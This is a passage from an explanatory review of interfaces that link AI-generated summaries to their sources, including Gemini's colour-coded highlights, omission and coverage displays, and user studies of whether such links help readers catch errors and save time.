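A reader sees the model's label and not the human one, so the columns matter more than the rows. GPT-4o used "inference" 979 times and was right 299 times (31%). If a display coloured inferences differently to warn readers to check the reasoning, most warnings would appear on quotations and paraphrases. The confusion over quotations is easier to fix, because an ordinary program can detect copied wording by comparing the two texts.

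TROVE's labels would not help with sentence B. The sentence is a paraphrase, or arguably a partial copy, so "compression" and "quotation" would both be reasonable, but the reader would not learn from either that the summary overstates the source. A contradiction would fall under "others", along with everything else that doesn't fit the named categories. Zhu and colleagues also note that their texts contain no hallucinations, because they took them from existing datasets instead of having models write them. The benchmark therefore can't show how models would label an invented or distorted claim.

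### Google's green and orange highlights

Google brought colour-coded checking to a mass audience in September 2023, when it added a double-check button to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Google said at the launch that when a user clicked the button, Bard would search the web for content to support its response and highlight the statements it could evaluate. Users could click a highlight to see what the search had found. Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes a test in which the feature flagged a sentence in an answer about the band Radiohead. The sentence credited the band with nine Brit Awards, but it had won none.

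In March 2026, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* still listed three possible results:

- Green meant that Google Search had found content "likely similar" to the statement.
- Orange meant that it had found content likely to differ from the statement, or nothing relevant.
- No highlight meant that there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or that it wasn't meant as a factual claim.

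Orange therefore covered both a conflict, where the reader should compare the two accounts, and a search that found nothing, where the reader should look elsewhere. The green links weren't strictly provenance links, since Google warned that Gemini had not necessarily used the linked page. The colours could also be misleading for a summary of a private document. A web search would not find an unpublished incident report, so sentence A could turn orange even though the report supports it word for word.

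*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested the feature on 231 chatbot answers about cancer drugs. The researchers could compare 985 green and 185 orange highlights with their own evaluations, and they rated 981 of the green ones and all the orange ones "true". If "true" describes the highlighted statements, every orange statement was correct and the four false ones were green. If it describes the highlights themselves, the feature was almost always right.

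Google appears to have dropped the feature since then. By October 2026 the help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which explains how to open a list of sources and no longer mentions double-checking or coloured highlights. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app do not announce a withdrawal in the entries from September 2025 to July 2026.

### False reassurance, colour vision and clutter

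Green suggests that a statement is safe to rely on, even if the designer meant something else. Google's green meant only that similar content existed, so sentence B could be marked green because it is similar to source sentence 1. Platformer noted at the launch that users would often still have to open the linked pages to check that Bard had interpreted them correctly.

Labels from newer models can also give readers false reassurance. For Attribution Gradients, a doctoral student checked the 113 excerpts that participants could have seen. The student agreed with 73.5% of GPT-5.1's "support" labels (75 of 102) and considered nearly all the others relevant to the claim but lacking specific evidence. The "contradict" labels, of which there were only about 11, were all correct. The bars that count the excerpts could make the wrong support labels more misleading, because a long bar looks like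 strong corroboration.

The most common forms of colour-vision deficiency make reds, greens and oranges hard to tell apart, which is a problem for Google's highlights and for the traffic-light underlines in Story Assistant. Attribution Gradients avoids green, but it distinguishes contradiction from support by red versus black and pink versus grey, and people who see red as dark may confuse the colours in each pair. SummVis is easier for these readers because it relies mainly on solid lines, dotted lines and bold type, which would also be clear in black-and-white print. A display that needs colour can repeat the message in a word or symbol, such as "partly supported" beside sentence B.

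Different line styles would also let a display show reuse and support at the same time, but each extra layer makes the summary harder to read. One of SumSifter's testers found even plain numbered links distracting. Vig and colleagues kept their marks light for this reason, though a ten-sentence summary could still need ten underline colours. Attribution Gradients hides its evidence until the reader clicks, which keeps the answer readable but makes contradictions easier to miss. Only seven of the 15 participants filtered for excerpts that contradicted the claim.

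A designer could instead mark only the doubtful sentences and leave supported ones plain. The page would be cleaner, and readers would not see green marks and feel they could skip the source. But they may assume an unmarked sentence has been approved, when the program may have failed to check it.

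## Showing which source material went unused

The links described so far all start from a sentence in the summary, so none of them leads to the payroll records in sentence 3 of the incident report or the software flaw in sentence 5. A reader could check all three summary sentences correctly and still not know that an earlier report had given a different cause.

To find omissions, a program has to start from the source and look for matches in the summary. The word-overlap grid calculated earlier works for this too if the program takes the highest score in each row instead of each column:

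| Source sentence | Best match in the summary | Overlap | Used, at a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen password | B | 7/8 | Yes |
| 2. Three servers | A | 4/4 | Yes |
| 3. Payroll records | A | 1/4 | No |
| 4. No outage | None | 0 | No |
| 5. Software flaw | C | 1/5 | No |

Two of the five source sentences count as used, which gives the 40% coverage calculated earlier. This figure does not show whether the summary reported the material accurately.

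### Why coverage needs a judgement of importance

Suppose an editor adds one more source sentence to the summary. Coverage rises to 60% whichever one the editor picks, although most readers could do without the news that there was no outage. A fairer measure gives each source sentence a weight for its importance:

weighted coverage = (total weight of the source sentences used) / (total weight of all source sentences)

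An analyst assessing the stolen-password explanation might give source sentences 1 to 5 weights of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 3. Someone who has to warn employees about stolen data might weight them 1, 1, 3, 0 and 0.

| Summary | Unweighted | Analyst's weights | Weights for warning employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| With "no outage" added | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| With the payroll records added | 60% | 63% | 100% |
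| With the software flaw added | 60% | 88% | 40% |

The two readers would choose different additions, and the unweighted figure can't help either of them choose, so someone has to supply the weights. *Summary Explorer* (Syed, Yousef and colleagues, 2021) calls deciding what is important "highly subjective" and leaves that decision to the viewer.

### Marking the text that a summary used

The simplest reverse view marks every source passage that the summary used, so any unmarked text went unused. Traceable Text has a key that shows all the linked source passages at once. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) also let the user pull unused material into the summary.

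Their summarising model has an extra variable, z, which records for each source word whether the model may copy it. The model works out the next word of the summary by considering the possible values of z:

p(next word | summary so far, source) = Σ_z p(next word | summary so far, source, z) × p(z | summary so far, source)

The user can highlight source text in blue to limit the model to that text. The system can also estimate which source words a finished summary drew on, and the interface underlines those words in red. Beside the article is a column of small boxes, one for each source sentence. A box gets a red border if the summary covers at least one word of its sentence. The whole column fits on the screen, so the user can see which sentences the summary left out, even in a long article.

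Gehrmann and colleagues demonstrate the tool with an invented user, Anna, who is summarising an article about water on Mars. She notices that the box for a sentence about the depth of an ancient ocean has no red border. She selects the sentence and asks the model to write from it. When she edits the result by hand, the red marks update.

Filling a gap this way can introduce a new error. The article attributed the claim about the ocean's depth to one person, Villanueva, but the model's new sentence attributed it to "nasa scientists". Anna tidied up a repeated phrase but didn't correct the attribution.

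The red borders can also hide omissions, because one covered word is enough to produce a border. The word "servers" in sentence A, for example, could put a red border on the box for the payroll records. The marks also depend on the accuracy of the model's backward estimate. Gehrmann and colleagues' first version scored well but revealed nothing useful in the interface, so they had to train a better one. The method also needs a model with the extra variable built in, so a developer can't simply add it to a commercial chatbot.

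Summary Explorer works on finished summaries from any system. Syed and colleagues built it for researchers and loaded it with the output of 55 summarisation systems. It offers three views of coverage, each with the source and the summary side by side:

- Content: which source sentences match a summary sentence.
- Entities: which names in the source also appear in the summary.
- Relations: which statements of who did what to whom appear in both.

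The views can differ in which source material they show as unused. The incident report contains no names of people or organisations, so the entity view would have little to compare. The relation view could list "two of the servers held payroll records" as missing from the summary.

The content view picks the two closest source sentences for each summary sentence, once by wording and once by meaning. Syed and colleagues describe no minimum score for a match. Sentence A's second match by meaning would probably be the payroll sentence, since both are about servers, and the display would then colour the payroll sentence as used. The content view would match even the invented ransom claim with two source sentences. But a summary sentence that merged four source sentences would leave some of them looking unused.

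Another view shades each source sentence by how many summaries contain something like it. The shading is a rough proxy for importance, because a sentence that dozens of systems used probably matters. It is less safe to assume that an unused sentence doesn't matter. News articles usually put the main facts first, and Syed and colleagues note that models learn to exploit this. Every system may therefore skip a sentence just because it comes late, as the software flaw does in the incident report.

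### Counting facts instead of sentences

Comparing a summary with its source sentence by sentence works poorly for some sources. In a deposition, where a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before a trial, a fact may be spread over a question and several short answers. The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) compares facts instead. A language model extracts each fact from the transcript as a self-contained sentence, with the page and line numbers that support it. A model then rates each fact as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0), and identifies which part is missing.

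One screen helps a lawyer choose between two summaries of the same deposition. Facts in both summaries are green, those only in summary A are blue, and those only in summary B are yellow. The screen also lists facts missing from both as possible additions. Green here means only that the summaries share a fact, so a reader used to displays where green marks supported statements could misread it. Another screen helps the lawyer correct a single summary, with the transcript on one side and a list of problems on the other.

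The prototype can report a fact as missing from the summary only if the model listed that fact, and the model's list may be incomplete. If the model failed to list the software flaw in the incident report, the display would not show it as missing, and the summary's score would improve from two facts out of five to two out of four. If the models that write the summary and list the facts tend to overlook the same things, the display will tend to leave out the omissions the lawyer most needs to see.

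The prototype does not rank facts by importance. Farzi and colleagues envision letting lawyers mark facts as vital and add facts the model missed, which would turn the list into a set of requirements for the summary. They tried the prototype on nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. They report no test with lawyers.

### Mapping a collection to find an omitted topic

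The Summary Verification Space, which Xu and colleagues presented in July 2026, shows each source document as a card on a two-dimensional canvas beside the summary. It is meant to help readers see whole topics missing from the summary. A list of unused sentences would be unmanageable for a summary of 60 documents.

The system first uses GPT-5.1 to split each summary sentence into claims, with instructions to keep attributions and hedges such as "likely". A program then selects as possible evidence any source sentence whose cosine similarity or word overlap with the claim is above a set threshold. GPT-5.1 uses these sentences to label the claim "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient evidence", gives a short reason and marks the decisive phrases.

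The background of each summary sentence shows the mix of labels among its claims. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the first half of a sentence about Hurricane Harvey is supported, but the second half gives the storm's category at landfall as 5 instead of the 4 in the source. Sentence B and the ransom claim from the incident report should both get "insufficient evidence", so the reader would need the explanation to tell whether a claim was overstated or invented.

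The canvas has two possible layouts. The summary-guided layout places documents according to their similarity to the summary. Let M_d[i, j] be the similarity between sentence i of document d and summary sentence j. The horizontal position depends on the strongest match anywhere in the document:

R_d = max over i and j of |M_d[i, j]|

The vertical position depends on which part of the summary the document matches. The program finds the document's best match for each summary sentence, ignoring negative values, and takes a weighted average of the sentence numbers from 1 to K:

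w_d(j) = max over i of max(M_d[i, j], 0)

μ_d = (1 × w_d(1) + 2 × w_d(2) + … + K × w_d(K)) / (w_d(1) + w_d(2) + … + w_d(K))

Here are three invented documents and a summary of three sentences:

| Document | w for sentence 1 | w for sentence 2 | w for sentence 3 | R | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.36 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.56 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.00 |

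Document X goes at the top left, nearest to the summary. Y goes lower and further right. Z, which the summary ignores, goes on the far right. The program spaces the cards evenly by rank, so the small drop in relevance from X to Y looks the same as the large one from Y to Z. Z is also level with summary sentence 2, although it matches none of the summary's three sentences. A reader looking for omissions therefore has to open the cards on the right, because their positions don't show where relevance ends.

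The source-guided layout starts from the collection. It computes an embedding for each whole document and uses UMAP, a standard method for drawing such data in two dimensions, to place similar documents close together. It then places each summary sentence among the documents that match it best:

p_j = Σ_d α_d(j) × z_d

Here z_d is the position of document d, and α_d(j) is its share of the total match with summary sentence j. If a document at (0, 0) has a share of 0.75 and one at (10, 0) has a share of 0.25, the sentence goes at (2.5, 0). If a cluster of documents has no summary sentence nearby, the summary may have left it out.

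Averaging can pull a summary sentence towards documents that match it poorly. Suppose 30 documents in one cluster each have a similarity of 0.6 to the sentence, while 30 in another each have 0.3. If the shares are proportional to similarity, the sentence will appear a third of the way from the first cluster to the second.

Xu and colleagues demonstrate the source-guided layout on 60 news articles, 30 about business and 30 about science. The summary sentences clustered in one region of the map. The system names the topics of any region the user draws a selection around, and it labeled this one "global infrastructure". Another region, labeled "Dark matter galaxy and scramjet advances", contained 26 documents and no summary sentences. The summary had left out most of the science articles, or 43% of the collection.

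The researchers devised this example themselves, and the collection suits the method because business and science articles separate easily on a map. Judging by its heading, even this "topic" seems to have been a mixture, since dark matter has little to do with scramjets, which are engines for very fast aircraft. An omission like the software flaw would be much harder to see, because it is one sentence in a document that the summary otherwise uses. The cards may even hide it. They highlight evidence for the summary and, to save space, fold away text that the program classifies as unrelated, which can easily include an omitted fact.

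### What the layout experiment tested

Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people from a university mailing list to compare the two layouts with a linear list of documents. Each person used all three versions, with a different set of 60 news articles for each, and answered ten questions per version.

| | Linear list | Source-guided layout | Summary-guided layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of ten | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
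| Mean time in minutes | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |

Both layouts improved scores by 2.28 points. The summary-guided layout was also clearly faster than the list. The source-guided layout saved less time, and that saving could be due to chance.

All three versions had the same links, labels and highlights, so the experiment tested the arrangement of the documents. It can't show whether links help people check a summary, because every participant had them.

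More than half of the improvement came from two questions, which asked what topics the source documents discussed and how many documents discussed a given topic. Compared with the list, the layouts raised the share of correct answers by 72–78 percentage points on the first question and 56–61 points on the second. Neither question requires reading the summary. Readers must know what is in the collection to spot an omission, but the participants may have learned this from the headings that appear when a user selects a region of the canvas. If the list had no such headings, the headings could explain much of the gain.

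None of the questions covered what the summary had left out. The closest one was whether the summary discussed one topic more than others. Five more people out of 18 answered it correctly with the source-guided layout than with the list, but the overall difference in accuracy among the three versions was not statistically significant.

The layouts made no significant overall difference to accuracy on the three questions about evidence for the summary's claims. One question asked participants to find a claim that the sources contradicted, and another asked for a claim that had too little evidence either way. The interface already put those labels beside the claims, so participants could answer both questions by reading them. The third asked which documents contributed to the system's label for a summary sentence. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which answers were correct.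 If they used the system's own labels, a participant who noticed and corrected a wrong label would have been marked wrong.

Some other questions may have a similar problem. For one, people had to identify the document most relevant to the summary, which the summary-guided layout places on the far left. The layout raised accuracy on this question by 33 percentage points, but if the correct answer came from the same similarity score, the question mainly tested whether people understood the map.

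The paper also describes the linear list inconsistently. The main text presents it as a fixed sequence, while an appendix describes a list ranked by relevance that reorders when the user clicks a summary sentence. One participant mentioned the ranking as the list's only good point. If the list was ranked, the most relevant document would have been at the top, which makes the 33-point difference harder to explain.

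### Whose views did Canada's summaries leave out?

When the source material is people's opinions, an omission can mean that a group goes unheard. The Government of Canada consulted the public about a new national AI strategy in October 2025, according to its *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the responsible ministry as saying that its summary report paraphrased or directly used text from an AI system, and that human reviewers checked and refined the system's analyses.

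Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the published summaries with the original responses on two topics: education and skills, and safety and public trust. After filtering out very short, duplicate, off-topic and French-language responses, the audit covered 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. The official summary of each topic had six sentences. A response's coverage score is its highest cosine similarity to any of them:

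c(i) = max over j of cos(e_i, s_j)

where e_i is the embedding of response i and s_j that of summary sentence j. This takes the highest value in each row, as in the incident report's grid. Mahajan counts a response as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average for its topic.

By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust. These figures are a poor measure of the summaries' quality, because the cut-off moves with the average. In any set of scores that follows a bell curve, about 16% fall more than one standard deviation below the average, so a much better summary could raise every score and still "exclude" about the same share.

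Mahajan grouped the responses by similarity and found that the excluded ones, those scoring below the cut-off, were concentrated in groups critical of AI. On education, 78.6% of the responses in a group criticising educational technology were excluded. On the other topic, the rate was 88.1% in a group distrustful of oversight. Groups closer to the official policy had rates near zero. This pattern does not follow automatically from the definition of exclusion, and the order of the groups stayed the same when Mahajan moved the cut-off.

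A low similarity score doesn't prove that a summary left something out. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The two are only moderately similar, but the summary represents the view in more general terms. One of the six sentences about trust mentions strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation, yet nearly nine in ten of the distrustful responses counted as excluded. Someone would have to read those responses to tell whether the sentence is too mild to represent them or the embeddings missed a fair generalisation.

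Mahajan also compared key phrases, extracting 30 from the education summary and 2,272 from the responses. About 77% of the summary's phrases could be traced to the responses, but only 13% of the responses' phrases had a match in the summary. Mahajan calls this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but that conclusion is too strong, because even a fair six-sentence summary could not reflect most of 2,272 phrases.

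The results for individual responses depend on the embedding model. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, and the rank correlations with the original coverage scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models gave the same result on whether a response was excluded in 86–91% of cases, but most responses are not excluded under any model, which raises the agreement rate. If each model excluded about 16% of responses, a second model would exclude only about 57–72% of those the first one did. The same groups came out worst with all three models, so the evidence about groups is stronger than the evidence about individual responses.

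The paper's main finding has not held up as well. In the April 2026 version, the official summaries had 9.1% and 8.0% lower average coverage than sets of six randomly chosen responses. Whole responses can be longer than summary sentences, which may have given the random sets an advantage. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version, Mahajan compares the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage in that comparison, although the statistical significance depended on the embedding model. Low scores are still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and oversight.

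The audit can't show that AI caused this pattern, because it included no summaries written entirely by people. It does suggest that length was not the only obstacle. According to the later abstract, extracts chosen for their coverage, and no longer than the official summaries, scored better than those summaries on responses that had not been used to choose the extracts. Mahajan has also released a tool that shows officials, as they revise a summary, which groups score low. It can also generate pages where participants look up whether a summary represented their own submission, and their answers would directly check the similarity scores.

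## Experiments on finding errors in summaries

To find out whether links help people catch errors, researchers need to compare readers who have links with readers who don't. Everyone in the Summary Verification Space experiment had links, and so did everyone who tested SumSifter on summaries with planted errors. Researchers have made the comparison and scored people's answers in two other experiments, one with medical notes and one with basketball reports.

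### Phrase links in medical notes

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) puts an AI-generated summary beside its source and links the two phrase by phrase. Linked phrases in the summary have a light blue background. When the reader hovers over one, the phrase and its source passage both turn a deeper blue. Hovering over a source passage also highlights the matching phrase in the summary. The source is otherwise unmarked, but the reader can hold down a key to show all its links at once.

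In one example, the summary tells a patient that an examination was mostly normal "apart from an abnormal heart sound". The link leads to "rubs II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla", medical shorthand that includes a heart murmur. A patient would struggle to find that passage by looking for words from the summary. However, the highlight starts with "rubs", a sound that the doctor apparently did not hear, since the note reads "without gallops, rubs".

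Three prompts to GPT-4 produce the summary and its links:

1. Summarise the note briefly and in plain language, concentrating on what matters to a non-expert.
2. Split the summary into claims that are as small as possible.
3. Match each claim to passages in the note.

The model does the matching after it has written the summary, so the links are evidence of support and not of influence.

Clinical informatics fellows, doctors training in health information systems, checked 159 links across ten notes. They judged 129 completely correct and 12 wrong. The other 18 had "semantic issues", meaning that the claim strayed slightly from the passage. For example, one claim had "sore throat and cough" where the passage had "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both. The wrong links came mainly from hallucinations in the summaries, though some led to only part of the relevant text.

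A link from a hallucinated claim can count as wrong and still help the reader. One summary stated that the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure. The link led to a line that described the patient's high blood pressure as stable and contained no request for tests, so a reader who followed it could see the conflict. A claim with no basis in the note should have no blue background, and the missing background also warns the reader.

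### Correct answers with and without links

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, and 20 finished the study. Sixteen of the recruits came from a patient and family advisory council, and the median age was 60. Each person answered eight questions about different notes and had links for half of the questions. The summaries for the first four questions contained real GPT-4 errors, which either contradicted the note or added information that wasn't in it. Doctors had verified the summaries and links for the other four, and the researchers told participants so. Every question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

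| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with errors | 70% correct (28 of 40) | 12.5% correct (5 of 40) |
| Verified summaries | 90% correct (36 of 40) | 75% correct (30 of 40) |

The difference for verified summaries was not statistically significant, but the difference for summaries with errors was far too large to be explained by chance. The significance test treated the answers as independent even though each person gave several. A difference this large would probably remain significant under a stricter test. Even with links, people incorrectly answered 12 of the 40 questions about summaries with errors.

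Readers answered correctly if they worked out what the note said. They did not have to report that the summary was wrong or decide which of its statements to doubt. Kambhamettu and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that required readers to notice and resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note. Each question therefore steered readers towards the faulty detail, a prompt that someone reading a summary for work would not have.

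Errors were also more common in the study than in ordinary use. When medical residents reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries of similar notes, they found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three. If one question in ten touched on an error, readers would answer 88% of questions correctly with links and 69% without, at the rates in the study. Most of that gap would come from the verified summaries, where the measured benefit of links could be due to chance.

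*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found no improvement in accuracy. Its method, SymGen, is for text based on structured data, such as a table of statistics from a basketball game. Where an ordinary model would write "Portland", a model using SymGen writes the placeholder "visitor.city", and a program fills in the value from the table. The display can therefore link the value to its exact cell. When a reader hovers over a number, the display names the statistic and highlights the cell.

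Three of the researchers checked these links in reports on 20 games and judged more than 99% of them correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program that searched the table for matching values after the reports were written was right less than half the time, presumably because the same number often appears in several cells.

In one experiment, 60 people recruited online each compared four reports with their tables and decided whether each report matched its table. Only two of the four reports had links. Each report had a 50% chance of containing one wrong number, which was within two of the correct value. Participants first practised on examples, some with errors, and the researchers rewarded correct answers. People were equally likely to identify errors with and without links.

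The way the researchers created the errors may partly explain this result. They replaced one placeholder with another that had a similar value, so the link from a wrong number led to a cell containing the same number. In a practice example, the report credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's percentage of successful three-point shots. A reader who compared only the numbers would see a match and would have to check the label to find the mistake. In the medical study, by contrast, a link could lead straight to text that contradicted the summary.

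The tasks also differed, as SymGen's readers had to search a whole report for one wrong number, while each medical question concerned a particular detail. A table with labelled rows is easier to search without links than a note full of medical shorthand. One participant said the comparison was still possible without links but took longer.

### How much time links save

Links saved readers time in both experiments without making them less accurate. For medical summaries with errors, people took an average of 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 minutes without. Across all eight questions, the averages were 1.4 and 2.5 minutes. SymGen's links cut the average time per report by about 20%, from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes.

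Answering one question about a note is much quicker than checking a whole summary. The doctors who verified summaries and links for Traceable Text typically needed 10 to 25 minutes per note, although a typical note had only 300 words and its summary 150. An analyst who must vouch for every claim is doing something closer to the doctors' task than to answering one question, and Kambhamettu and colleagues did not measure how much time links would save on that kind of checking.

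Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, timed experienced editors on longer documents. Two legal editors reviewed AI-generated summaries of the allegations in court cases, which averaged about 15 to 17 pages, and corrected them where necessary. The summaries came from a model that the researchers had trained on 800,000 cases, of a type that predates current language models. The researchers compared two ways of highlighting the case text:

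- Attention highlights shaded words in blue, with darker shades for words that had higher average attention weights while the model wrote the summary.
- Overlap highlights used a single shade to mark the sentences that best matched the summary in pairs of adjacent words.

Each editor reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without. Three weeks later, each reviewed 11 new cases with overlap highlights and 11 without. The table gives the median number of seconds per case.

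| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, both editors | 82.9 | 148.0 |
| Attention, editor 1 | 73.3 | 131.7 |
| Attention, editor 2 | 83.5 | 170.7 |
| Overlap, both editors | 117.9 | 119.5 |
| Overlap, editor 1 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Overlap, editor 2 | 129.5 | 128.0 |

Norkute and colleagues report a median saving of 37% with attention highlights and almost none with overlap highlights. But editor 1's time without highlights fell from 131.7 seconds in the first round to 72.2 in the second, slightly faster than with attention highlights. Practice or easier cases may therefore have changed the times as much as the highlights did. The study had only two editors, so its results do little more than justify a larger study.

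The researchers suggest that attention highlights worked better partly because they represented the model's decisions more closely. That is hard to assume, given the earlier evidence on attention weights. The two displays also differed in how much text they marked. The editors found useful details in the paler blue passages and sometimes added them to the summary. Overlap highlights led them to the right part of the document but often not to the detail they needed, and one editor sometimes spent extra time checking that the highlighted section was correct. A fairer comparison would mark the same amount of text with both methods.

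Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited summaries, so the editors may have worked faster because they checked less. One editor saw pale blue across a whole case but no highlighted injuries, and felt confident that any injuries would have been caught. The editor could not safely assume this, because the attention scores covered only the first 4,800 tokens of a case. The program gave all later text a score of zero, so an injury mentioned only after that point could never turn blue. The highlights did help an editor realise that a summary had wrongly described an insurance case as a car accident case.

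### Quotations are quicker to check

Checking time also depends on how freely the model rewords its sources. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions by stitching together quotations from web pages and reference texts. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer in three ways:

- The paraphrased version changed the wording but kept all the information.
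- The "entailed" version could leave out details and draw conclusions but not add claims.
- The "abstractive" version could also add claims of its own.

For a question about whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer listed facts about each film and director. The entailed answer was "No", with the two nationalities. All versions drew their citations from the same set of quotations.

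The researchers recruited 31 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and measured how long each person took to decide whether the citations supported everything in a sentence. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer than quoted ones. Among fully supported sentences, those with freer wording also took longer, so errors did not account for all the extra time.

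*Where did you get that?* repeats the finding that checking can take up to three times as long, but this finding comes from a less even comparison, in which GPT-4 answered without sources and Google's software looked for citations afterwards. Cited sentences in those answers had an average of 3.14 citations, compared with 1.19 in the quoted answers, so people had more to read. The number of citations can't fully explain the extra time, because answers from Google's Gemini had only one per cited sentence and still took longer to check than any of the versions built from quotations.

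The advantage of quotations also depended on the instructions, which told people to trust that every quotation was word for word, so they only had to judge whether it fitted its context. A display can guarantee this if a program has compared each quotation with the source. Quoted answers averaged 57 words and entailed answers 33, but checking a whole entailed answer still took about as long as checking a quoted one, or longer.

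An exact quotation can still mislead. One answer quoted a web page as saying that in India the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. On the page, those words were a statement in a multiple-choice question. Worledge and colleagues found only three such cases among 1,383 citations in quoted answers. A bigger drawback is that people rated the quoted answers less useful and less fluent than the entailed ones. A summary could lessen this drawback by quoting only the words where precision matters most, such as "likely" in the incident report.

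Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the accuracy of citations, not whether citations help people detect hallucinations. Their timings therefore show how much work a careful reader must do, but not how many errors that reader would find.

### Confidence and usability ratings

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the medical study, links made no significant difference to confidence, even though they raised the share of correct answers about flawed summaries from 12.5% to 70%. In the basketball study, average confidence rose with links from 4.44 to 4.63 on a five-point scale, and people rated the task easier (4.14 instead of 3.63), but they were no better at spotting errors. Ratings alone would have made SymGen's links look more helpful for finding errors than Traceable Text's.

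The newest of these studies collected only ratings and comments. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) asked 46 clinicians, from medical students to senior doctors, to try a display for summaries of long patient records. Clicking on any summary sentence opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the closest source sentence and highlights it. The sessions used invented patient records and took place between November 2023 and January 2024. The paper appeared in *JMIR Human Factors* in September 2026.

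The clinicians gave the display an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a score of 9 or 10 and six gave 6 or below. Its "net promoter score", the percentage of high scorers minus the percentage of low scorers, was 35.

Parambath and colleagues did not measure checking time, accuracy or the detection of unsupported statements, and no participant used a version without links. They say the study can't determine whether the display helps clinicians find errors. One clinician said that clicking saved a lot of time, but this was a personal impression. All three researchers disclose that they hold shares in the company that developed the display.

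The ratings are also weak evidence of whether the links were right. The program chose the source sentence whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to that of the summary sentence. It classed a match as "verified" if the score was at least 0.70, a cut-off the developers chose after internal review by clinicians. Sentence B of the incident report would probably pass, even though it adds the word "highly".

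Clinicians said they wanted to check selected statements, especially important or surprising ones. This makes sense when time is short, but they could easily miss a mistake that sounds ordinary. Participants in the Traceable Text study could also read freely, using notes from their own medical records. Some followed links from the summary to find details, and others started with the note and used the summary to understand it. Kambhamettu and colleagues describe only two as using the links largely to check whether the summary was true. All 20 said they would use the display for their notes in future.

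### The designs side by side

The studies differ in what they counted as success and in how often their readers met an error.

| Study | Participants | Material | Share of wrong statements | Outcome | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 20, mostly from a patient advisory council | Medical notes of about 300 words | An error behind four of eight questions | Correct answers up from 12.5% to 70% on flawed summaries; faster answers | Notes, summaries and questions |
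| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | 60 people recruited online | Basketball reports and statistics | One number in about half the reports | Errors caught equally often; 20% less time | Reports and tables |
| Norkute and colleagues | 2 legal editors | Court cases of about 15–17 pages | Not reported | 37% less time with attention highlights; no saving with overlap highlights | Editors; average length and type of case |
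| Worledge and colleagues | 31 people recruited online | Answers to general and medical questions | Not fixed; unsupported content rose with freer wording | Paraphrases over 40% slower to check than quotations | Source quotations, for the versions rewritten from them |
| Parambath and colleagues | 46 clinicians | Two invented patient records | Not reported | Usability score of 86.25 out of 100 | No comparison |

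Language models from 2024 or earlier wrote these summaries and answers. If current models make fewer and subtler mistakes, readers may have less reason to open a link and may find it harder to recognise an error when they do.

### Wrong links, long sources and working analysts

None of these studies tested wrong links on their own. That would require showing the same statement to some readers with a correct link and to others with a wrong one. The incident report could provide the material:

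| Summary sentence | Correct link | Wrong link |
|---|---|---|
| A. Three servers were affected. | "Three servers were affected." | "Staff reported no outage." |
| B. Attackers highly likely entered through a stolen password. | "Attackers likely entered the network through a stolen password." | "An earlier report had blamed a software flaw." |

A wrong link might lead readers to reject sentence A, which is correct. With sentence B, a wrong link would keep readers from seeing the word "likely", which shows that the sentence exaggerates, but it might also make them suspicious for a different reason. Comparing all four combinations of sentence and link would separate the effect of a bad link from that of a bad statement.

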